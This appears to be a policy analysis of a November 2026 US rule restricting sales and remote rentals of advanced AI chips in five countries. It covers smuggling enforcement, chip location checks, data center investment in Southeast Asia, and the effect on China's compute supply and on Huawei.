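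Outsiders will struggle to tell whether enforcement is working. Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule leaves open how officials will measure success, and how much they could have achieved by enforcing the existing controls better. A rise in prosecutions could mean either more smuggling or better detection. Resellers' markup in China may be a better indicator because it should grow if smuggling becomes harder, although it would also grow if demand rose.

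### Penalties

The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip sale, twice the value is nearly always greater. Willful violators can face up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also bar violators from trading in American goods.

Fines have been rising, and pending legislation could raise them further, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, twice what the shipments were worth.

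Such fines matter to a company like Applied Materials, but they may not deter smugglers. Someone who buys $10 million worth of servers and resells them at the usual markup of 50 to 100 percent makes $5 million to $10 million before expenses. The maximum civil fine would be $20 million, so smuggling is financially worthwhile unless the chance of paying that fine is above 25 to 50 percent, depending on the markup. Epoch AI's median estimate is that only 25 percent of smuggling is discovered, and a foreign shell company may not pay the fine even if it is caught.

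Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the United States can arrest. One of the three Super Micro defendants was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Data center operators probably worry more about losing access to new Nvidia chips than about a fine, and BIS can cut off their access without winning a court case.

Companies that report their own past violations to BIS usually receive a smaller penalty. Crowell & Moring suggests that companies consider reporting sales that violated the headquarters test. The decision is difficult for some operators with Chinese customers because the legality of earlier rentals is disputed.

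### The threat to countries that tolerate evasion

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider several measures against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule:

- **Import restrictions.** These could do the most damage, because the United States is a major customer for Southeast Asian electronics. BIS can investigate whether imports threaten national security, but the president would normally decide on the restrictions.
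- **New license requirements for advanced chips.** The five listed countries already have these for most buyers, so BIS would have to end the exclusion for American companies or review applications more strictly. For an unlisted country such as the Philippines, the threat is more straightforward.
- **A lower status in the export control system.** Singapore has the most to lose. It is in Country Group A:6, which lets it receive some sensitive goods under a license exception. Moving Malaysia or Thailand to Group D:1, where Vietnam is, would bring license requirements for many products unrelated to AI.
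- **Action against companies and people.** BIS could put them on the Entity List or issue a temporary denial order, which bans exports to them for up to 180 days at a time and is renewable.

The rule's summary doesn't define tolerating evasion. A government that ignores clear evidence of smuggling presumably tolerates it, but one whose customs service lacks the staff to open crates might not. The vagueness gives US officials more leverage, since a government can't know how much enforcement is enough, but it also makes the threat less credible. The broader measures would hurt American companies that manufacture in Malaysia or run data centers in Singapore, so Washington is more likely to begin with measures against individual companies.

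### Checking where a chip is

If every chip could prove its location, BIS would depend less on paperwork and site visits. In the usual proposal, each chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which it uses to sign a reply when a trusted server contacts it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay before the reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away:

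maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply over fiber. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key. The method gives only a rough location, but it can show that a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore rather than in China.

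In 2025, Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's location software used communication delays to estimate where chips were. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is at most a few percent of the millions Nvidia has sold. On November 30, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, and that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. It is less clear whether companies that already have their chips must install the tool.

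This is a change from August 2025, when Nvidia argued publicly against building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips because hackers could exploit them. A location check is less intrusive because it doesn't let anyone turn off the chip. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia now also supports efforts in Congress to write the remote-access control into law.

Lawmakers have proposed going further with the Chip Security Act, which American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists among the bills meant to preserve America's lead in AI. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require covered chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. A law could cover every manufacturer, whereas Nvidia's policy applies only to its own chips, and the company can loosen it.

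A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, so the tool won't find chips already in China, but it can show that they have gone missing. If 500 chips in Johor stop replying on the same day, BIS knows where to send its officer. That would be a big improvement on waiting for an anonymous tip, if Nvidia passes on the information quickly.

Location checks help much less in enforcing the remote-access control, because a chip that a Beijing company rents in Johor is where it should be. Stanciuc's account, in which the tool verifies the chips themselves, fits the technology better than *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), which describes it as verifying the identity and location of the chips' users. Verifying users would make the tool more useful here. BIS still needs operators to check who is renting the chips.

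### Will the business move to other countries?

One objection to a list of five countries is that Chinese buyers will use a country that isn't on it. After BIS lengthened its list in 2023, much of the known diversion went through Southeast Asian countries it had left off.

The remote-access control applies worldwide, so ByteDance can't avoid it by renting 36,000 chips in the Philippines or Japan instead of Malaysia. For large rentals, this is a good answer to the concern that customers will move to another country. Data centers that size are also slow to build, need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

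The reply is much weaker for smuggling. The headquarters test and the ban on knowingly diverting chips already applied worldwide before November 2026, and smugglers got around them by lying about the buyer. The destination control makes lying harder in the five countries because an official reviews most sales, but in an unlisted country the supplier is again the main safeguard. A smuggler may also need only a plausible company and a warehouse, which are much quicker to move than a working data center and its power connection.

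BIS can respond by adding countries to the list, and trade data should show a surge in shipments. But the data usually appear a month or more after the goods arrive, and officials then need time to decide. If the Super Micro charges are true, smugglers can move a very large number of servers in that time. Smuggling will therefore probably shift at least partly to unlisted countries, while large rentals will be harder to move. Mandatory location checks would help most with smuggling, since they work the same way in every country.

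## What does the rule mean for the five countries and their data centers?

Malaysia probably has the most to lose from the November 2026 rule. People in the industry estimate that about half of its data center capacity serves the Chinese market. In all five countries, American cloud companies can still bring in covered chips without a license, while local operators have to wait for one. Neither can rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies without permission, unless it is for recommendation systems. The Southeast Asian governments have mostly promised to cooperate or study the rule, but Malaysia complains that it can't police chips without knowing who imports them.

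### How much is at stake

On November 4, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counted 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Most of that is still only planned. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) gives the country's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the maximum, which is presumably what is running now.

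Investment is growing just as fast. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. In 2021, it approved RM1.25 billion of data center investment. But approvals may have slowed before the Megaspeed scandal. Teoh reports RM95.8 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of nearly RM48 billion a quarter, which leaves less than RM28 billion for the third quarter. A few large projects could explain the difference.

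A shortage of land and power was limiting growth in Singapore well before the rule. In May 2024, the government counted more than 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity and planned to add at least 300 megawatts. Some of the overflow has gone to Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Thailand has about 750 billion baht (roughly US$23 billion) of large data center projects, according to Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026). In Brazil, the biggest known project at risk is TikTok's data center at Pecém. The company said in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about US$38 billion) there.

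Companies in Singapore used only about 1 percent of Nvidia's chips in 2025, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Nvidia's revenue was more than $200 billion in the fiscal year that covered most of 2025, so 1 percent would be about $2 billion of hardware. Chips that a Singaporean company pays for but has delivered to Japan don't need a license under the destination control.

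Estimates of the Chinese share of demand are rough. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) gives 32 to 63 percent of capacity as "China-linked", apparently for Southeast Asia as a whole. The range is probably this wide because "linked" could refer to an owner, an investor or a customer. The New York Times counted 29 Chinese-linked sites out of 85, or 34 percent, which is near the bottom of the range, though it counted buildings instead of capacity.

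If half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, current Chinese demand is about 700 megawatts. Under the remote-access control, each data center can rent about 1 megawatt of H100s to Chinese customers without a license. If all 117 Malaysian projects were running, none were linked, and each rented out that maximum, they would supply about 117 megawatts, a sixth of that demand.

Not all of the rest would need licenses. Some of it is for ordinary servers without covered chips, and some is for recommendation systems. Mustaffa reports that Malaysian data centers also host social media and e-commerce applications, so their exposure varies. Nobody has published how much of the 700 megawatts is for training or running large AI models, the part most at risk.

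### American cloud companies and their local competitors

According to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), the rule creates a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore by imposing strict licensing on local and other non-American operators while exempting Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that American companies will have a similar advantage in Thailand and that data centers there may face higher costs.

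Delay could hurt local operators even if BIS approves most applications. If a Malaysian bank wants to rent 2,000 chips from next April, Microsoft can order them today and give the bank a date. A Malaysian cloud company has to apply for a license first, so it can't promise when or whether the chips will arrive. That gives the bank a reason to choose Microsoft, even though neither supplier would be serving a Chinese customer.

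The exclusion gives American companies an advantage in serving customers other than Chinese companies. It is less useful to those that hoped to rent to Chinese companies, because the remote-access control applies to American companies too.

Local companies that only provide buildings, power and cooling are in a better position than local cloud companies. A landlord in Johor can still lease its halls to American tenants who import their own servers. It loses out if it built those halls for Chinese customers, or for a cloud company that planned to serve them. Digital Realty is an American landlord, but that probably doesn't help a Singaporean tenant import chips. Its Asia-Pacific head, Serene Nah, pointed out the day after the announcement that "it's still an interim rule", Ang reports.

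The destination control changes little for Chinese-owned operators because they already needed licenses under the headquarters test. The remote-access control affects them more because it stops them from getting around that test by renting large clusters from their neighbors.

Nvidia's cloud partners had to limit their Chinese business even before November. According to Teoh, Nvidia makes them collect some information about their customers and caps the Chinese share at 49 percent of the services they offer. Under that cap, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented about 4,900 to Chinese companies. The new limit without a license is 758, regardless of the data center's size.

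### What lenders and investors did

On November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, banking executives told Teoh that lenders had paused about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers and that the delays could last up to six months. Lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to the prospect of controls with unknown terms. The rule settled some of those terms, but a lender still can't tell whether a particular borrower will get its license. Investigations also worry lenders. One investment banker said "no lender will touch you" once the United States starts a probe into your company.

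Share prices also fell before the rule. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about US$1.3 billion), in the week of November 10. An analyst told Teoh that the concern was how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed was using.

Shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35 percent on November 17, the first trading day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The company lays power cables and builds substations, so it depends more on new construction than on who rents existing machines. The one-day fall shows that some investors were alarmed, but it is weak evidence of how many data centers Malaysia will build.

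Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but that investors have become more selective. Projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply, could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project, now based in Shanghai, thinks up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed up for in Southeast Asia may never be built.

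His explanation makes that figure less dramatic. He said operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, because the possible profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. They earmarked about half for Chinese clients. Operators reserved some of that capacity in the hope of future demand, and they might have abandoned part of it even without a new rule.

Investors also have to consider what the US government might do next. Wen reports that lawmakers are trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

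### Singapore's response

Within hours of the announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" for companies in the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that his government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. He expected some effect on trade passing through Singapore but thought the country could manage it. He was mainly concerned about the chips that companies use there.

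Wong also said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against businesses that use the country to get around them. In practice it has relied on its own laws, which is why the Aperia case is a fraud prosecution.

Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on the day Wong spoke. Tham reports that they agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access but did not announce any. These could include faster licenses for users that both governments have vetted. That would suit Singapore, since relatively few chips stay there and its officials say they already track local use closely.

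### Malaysia's response

Malaysia already had its own export control before the US rule. Since July 14, 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country, as The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported that day. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that someone could misuse the chips.

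The trade ministry based the requirement on a "catch-all" provision of the Strategic Trade Act. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that this provision covers unlisted goods that may help spread weapons of mass destruction. The provision is poorly suited to controlling chips that a Chinese company wants for a video app, because an exporter could argue that it had no reason to suspect a weapons program.

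A bigger weakness is that the permits cover only chips leaving the country. Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips, and data centers don't have to disclose their end users. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for a permit, and without good import records, customs officers can't easily tell that chips have gone missing.

The Malaysian government changed its position on Megaspeed within eight days in November. On November 10, Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company. By November 18, Malaysia was investigating it, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

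Johari told data centers that day to comply with the American rule. He also said he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule applies to data centers that serve third parties. The next day, a deputy minister promised parliament a review of AI chip shipments, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

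On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having the investment agency tell data centers not to host the companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

Johari then asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, but it is also an admission that Malaysia doesn't know who the importers are, which it could find out without American help by requiring them to register.

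Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim seems to have been describing a different rule. On December 1, he told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept limits that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. The published descriptions of the November rule contain no such condition. The destination control mainly governs who receives chips in Malaysia, while Anwar was describing where chips made there can be sent. He may have meant another part of the trade talks with Washington.

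The confusion matters because Malaysia's chip factories employ far more people than its data centers. On December 6, Anwar called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Job losses on that scale look unlikely from this rule alone, since BIS kept the license exception for chip manufacturing. Anwar asked two ministers to find out from manufacturers what the impact would be. He is also seeking a common position within ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, and has begun talks with Wong on a joint approach.

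### Thailand, Indonesia and the trade agreements

Thai officials have been calmer. The Board of Investment, which approves incentives for large projects, said Thailand would not be affected because its main digital investors are American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The central bank expects a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

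That is probably right for the American projects and too optimistic for the rest. TDRI, a Thai think tank, sorts projects into three risk groups by how much they depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies. Thailand's exposure comes largely through Chinese customers (Thailand Business News, *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline*, 2026). An investment promoter also has little reason to emphasize projects that might fail.

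Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment, Ang reports.

Malaysia had already promised to help the United States with export controls in the trade agreement it signed in October 2025, and the White House announced similar promises in trade frameworks with Indonesia and Thailand that year. The promises were general, and they didn't keep any of the three countries off the list. The deals also became less valuable to these countries in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the deals were meant to reduce.

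### Are these countries paying for other people's smuggling?

The complaint has some merit. Two of the three Super Micro defendants worked for an American supplier, but a Malaysian operator with a clean record and no Chinese customers now needs a license, while its American competitors don't.

Singapore and Malaysia also say that Washington hasn't given them enough information. Singaporean authorities said on November 12 that in their 2025 investigation they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Garekar reports that Singapore had repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI, especially about Super Micro. Five days later, however, Teo and Kessler acknowledged a strong record of cooperation. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips illegally and could not "simply accuse" companies.

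BIS justifies the list by the risk of diversion, which can exist even if a government has done nothing wrong. Malaysia's and Singapore's statements about their own controls partly support this reasoning. Malaysia says it doesn't know who imports the chips, and Singapore says it doesn't enforce American export controls. If no local official checks the buyer before a sale, a license review in Washington adds a check that is otherwise missing. Malaysia's permit requirement may have improved the situation, but Aperia made its purchases before the requirement existed, so that case can't show whether it works.

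The rule should also give BIS much of the information Johari wants. Suppliers will have to name their buyers in license applications and report shipments to American recipients. US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, but officials can release it if they decide doing so is in the national interest. If BIS refuses to share even the names of importers, Malaysia's complaint will be much stronger.

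Vietnam and the Gulf states are not on the new list because the older country groups already cover them. Taiwan's omission is harder to defend, since Super Micro allegedly sent many of the diverted servers through its facilities there. But a license requirement for Taiwan could slow the factories that make most of the world's AI chips and servers, including those bound for the United States.

Brazil's listing looks particularly odd given that Japan was left off. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Nvidia's newest chips in a Japanese company's data center in Osaka. Omitting Japan is consistent with BIS's stated concern about diversion, since renting chips is not diverting them. But the most likely reason for listing Brazil, the TikTok data center, also involves a Chinese company using chips without moving them to another country. Japan's close alliance with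 the United States may explain the difference, although Thailand is a treaty ally too.

EconoTimes notes that the rule doesn't force Southeast Asian companies to give up Chinese customers altogether. Greg Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects the choice between American and Chinese technology to get "progressively harder" until companies have to decide. Without country-by-country evidence from BIS, Malaysia can't know whether registering every imported chip would be enough to get it off the list. Governments can ask for clear criteria in their comments on the rule.

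## How far will the rule hold back Chinese AI, and how has Beijing responded?

In 2026, Chinese AI developers probably got between a quarter and just over a third of their computing power from rented chips abroad. If the November 2026 rule ended all of those rentals, China's total supply of computing power could still grow by about 30 percent in 2027, rather than nearly doubling as it had been on course to do. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect, but the meeting did not change the rule. Beijing had threatened countermeasures but had announced none by then.

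### How much computing power do Chinese developers rent?

In spring 2026, Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies owned or could use. He measured them in H100-equivalents and sorted them by source:

| Source | Median estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
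| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million, or a seventh of the world's supply. In the companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino reached the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese AI models need. He admits that his method involves more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

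The figure for rentals is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria added up the known clusters and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses through Oracle, an American cloud company. The range is wide mainly because cloud providers don't publish how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and the four big American providers would not tell Zakaria.

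A newer study, published in October 2026 by the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), found that Chinese AI companies got about 24 percent of their computing power from data centers abroad and 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to 정 (2026) in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also puts the combined share at almost half. IFP and Zakaria both estimate the computing power rented abroad at roughly a million H100-equivalents, but IFP's percentage is lower, mostly because it estimates a higher total for Chinese AI companies.

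These shares probably understate how much the rented chips matter for training. Many of the rented chips are Nvidia's newest, in large clusters that the manufacturer will repair, while nearly half of the computing power China bought legally is in H20s, which are slow at training. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. I think he is wrong, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, and a few milliseconds' delay in reaching an engineer in Beijing makes little difference. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

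The companies' own statements also suggest that they train on rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press story. Alibaba warned a day later that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad.

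Smaller developers may be hit harder. 정 reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses access to chips abroad. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has had trouble with GLM-5.5, a model it planned to release in November. The rule lets data centers keep serving existing Chinese customers until February 17, so it can't be the whole reason. But operators may have cut customers off early or canceled planned expansions.

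### What the rule removes and what it leaves

IFP projected that, without the rule, China's computing power would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. Those totals include rentals abroad, which would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. Without any rentals, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027, about a third less than projected but still more than at the end of 2026.

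The actual loss could be smaller because some rentals will continue, but small rentals can't replace much. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centers to rent a million H100s at 758 per data center.

Renting computing power inside the United States, which the rule apparently doesn't restrict, could replace far more. American cloud companies own about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power, and much of it is in the United States. A Chinese developer that lost access to a cluster in Johor could try to rent one in Virginia. I doubt many American companies would agree to a large contract while Congress is investigating Nvidia, but their reluctance would be political and could fade.

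The November rule also depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on whose model the chips are running, so it does little to keep Chinese models from spreading through data centers with American chips. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a Malaysian company can download a model and offer it to local users on any number of Nvidia chips. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these data centers give Chinese models a platform to spread.

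The rule may encourage Chinese developers to split their work between countries. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that they may train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The license requirement covers both uses, but rentals below the limit are more useful for running models than for training them.

The rule does not affect chips already in China. SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, though SemiAnalysis may also be counting most of 2026. Companies that can no longer rent chips have more reason to buy smuggled ones. Whether they can get them depends on the new license checks and on enforcement. 정 reports that the Commerce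 Department is increasing its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and wants 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress funds them.

For now, the supply of rented chips may be shrinking faster than the rule requires. According to 정, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

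### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

While BIS was working toward limits on rentals, it was also making it easier to sell chips to China. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials had refused such sales by default. Under the January rule, they review applications case by case if the chip is no more powerful than about an H200 and the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

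Federal Register (2026) sets out the main ones:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
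- The Chinese buyer must have security measures and screen its own customers, so that a banned company can't use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still has a presumption of denial for requests to send the same chips to China from other countries.

The 50 percent limit is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send up to 500,000 to China. That is about half of what Zakaria thinks Chinese companies were renting abroad.

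Few H200s seem to have arrived in China. Zakaria left them out of his count in the spring because the orders were unconfirmed, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described the shipments as stalled. ABC News reports that by November 19, Nvidia was "no longer shipping" H200s to China, which suggests it had shipped some, but it is unclear how many. Nvidia took this position while Jensen Huang was out of office, so it could change now that he is back.

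Beijing is partly responsible for the low sales. Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. They blamed American restrictions and a Chinese push to meet up to 80 percent of demand with domestic chips.

### Does it make sense to license sales and restrict rentals?

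US policy lets a company in Shanghai apply to own H200s but makes it harder for the same company to rent them in Malaysia, which looks odd. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s helps China develop better models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. BIS says it wants to prevent that outcome by restricting rentals.

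The two policies conflict less than they seem to, since both require a license and provide for case-by-case review, and small rentals need no license.

The best argument for treating sales and rentals differently is that they involve different chips. The January policy stops at a TPP of 21,000, while a B200 has 36,000. Chinese companies were renting B200s and similar chips in Southeast Asia that they could not legally buy at home. Officials could reasonably want to sell China older chips while keeping it away from the newest ones. But BIS did not exempt H200 rentals from the remote-access control, which suggests that this was not its only aim.

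Another argument is that officials know the buyer, the quantity and the remote users in a licensed sale, whereas until November nobody had to tell them about a rental in Johor. That is a good reason to require reports on rentals, but a weaker reason to restrict them.

If I had to let Chinese customers either buy or rent the same chip, I would let them rent it. Renting allows more control, because an operator can cut off a customer, whereas nobody in Washington can switch off an H200 in Shanghai. It also leaves the hardware, and much of the income, with companies outside China.

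I don't think a single strategy explains both policies. Trump approved the H200 sales as part of a commercial deal, and the rental rule came out ten months later during a scandal about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips. The inconsistency matters less now that Nvidia has decided to stop shipping, at least for the time being.

### Will the rule slow Chinese AI or help Chinese chipmakers?

David Feith, a former State Department official, argues for tight controls because scale matters more and more in frontier AI. Developers with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. He thinks China can't make up the difference with its own chips, because Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and Huawei can't produce many.

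Others have argued that controls take customers from American companies and give the market to Huawei. Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument two months later, when he defended sales of the weaker H20 as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, some of which his department's new rule now denies them.

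The evidence on Huawei's output favors Feith for the next year or two. He cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At about two and a half H100s to a B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had been on course to add 1.8 million H100-equivalents in rentals during 2027. Huawei would have to increase its production several times over to replace those rentals.

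Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to trail it by three to four years until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. More orders from Tencent or ByteDance won't quickly fix the memory shortage.

Some of Huawei's past output wasn't really domestic either. Zakaria counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B processors and 650,000 of the 910C, which contains two of the same dies. Together they would have needed about 1.9 million dies, close to the number TSMC reportedly made for Huawei before cutting off Sophgo. TSMC may therefore have made much of the output he lists as Chinese in Taiwan.

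Estimates of the performance of Huawei's newest chip vary. Epoch AI's estimate, which is the better guide to training, puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, two chips that differ only in their memory. It also puts the chip at 2.8 times the H20's performance, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers, which the H20 doesn't support natively.

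But the evidence does support Huang and Lutnick's claim, which was about market share. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers because of the rule. Most of Huawei's growth came before the rule, though, and Beijing was promoting domestic chips anyway, so the rule strengthens a trend that would probably have continued without it.

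Both sides can therefore be right, because Huawei could grow by 60 percent a year and take most of the Chinese market while Chinese developers still have far less computing power than their American rivals. The effect after 2028 is harder to predict. If Chinese companies solve the memory problem, the money they are now moving to Huawei will have helped them do it, and US export controls will hold them back less.

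The cost to American companies looks modest so far. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. By comparison, Moody's expects the six largest American cloud companies to invest more than $785 billion in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). Nvidia can probably sell most of the affected chips to other buyers. Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion, so they would have been far behind the American companies even with free access to Nvidia's chips.

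Luong finds that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with the best Western models despite their shortage of chips, which suggests that they can partly make up for it with better methods. But they were also renting Nvidia chips at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew American officials' attention to legal rentals abroad. If developers like Moonshot got close to the frontier with rented chips, their success is weak evidence of how they will do without them. The best evidence available is still only Moonshot's own forecast of slower releases.

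The military argument for the rule is weaker, because an army doesn't need to train a frontier model to use one. It can download an open-weight model and run it on a small number of chips that are already in China. Fewer chips should still mean less capable Chinese models for any purpose, including weapons and spying, so the rule could delay the most advanced military uses by delaying the models they depend on. It won't do much to slow other military uses.

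### Beijing's response and the Shenzhen meeting

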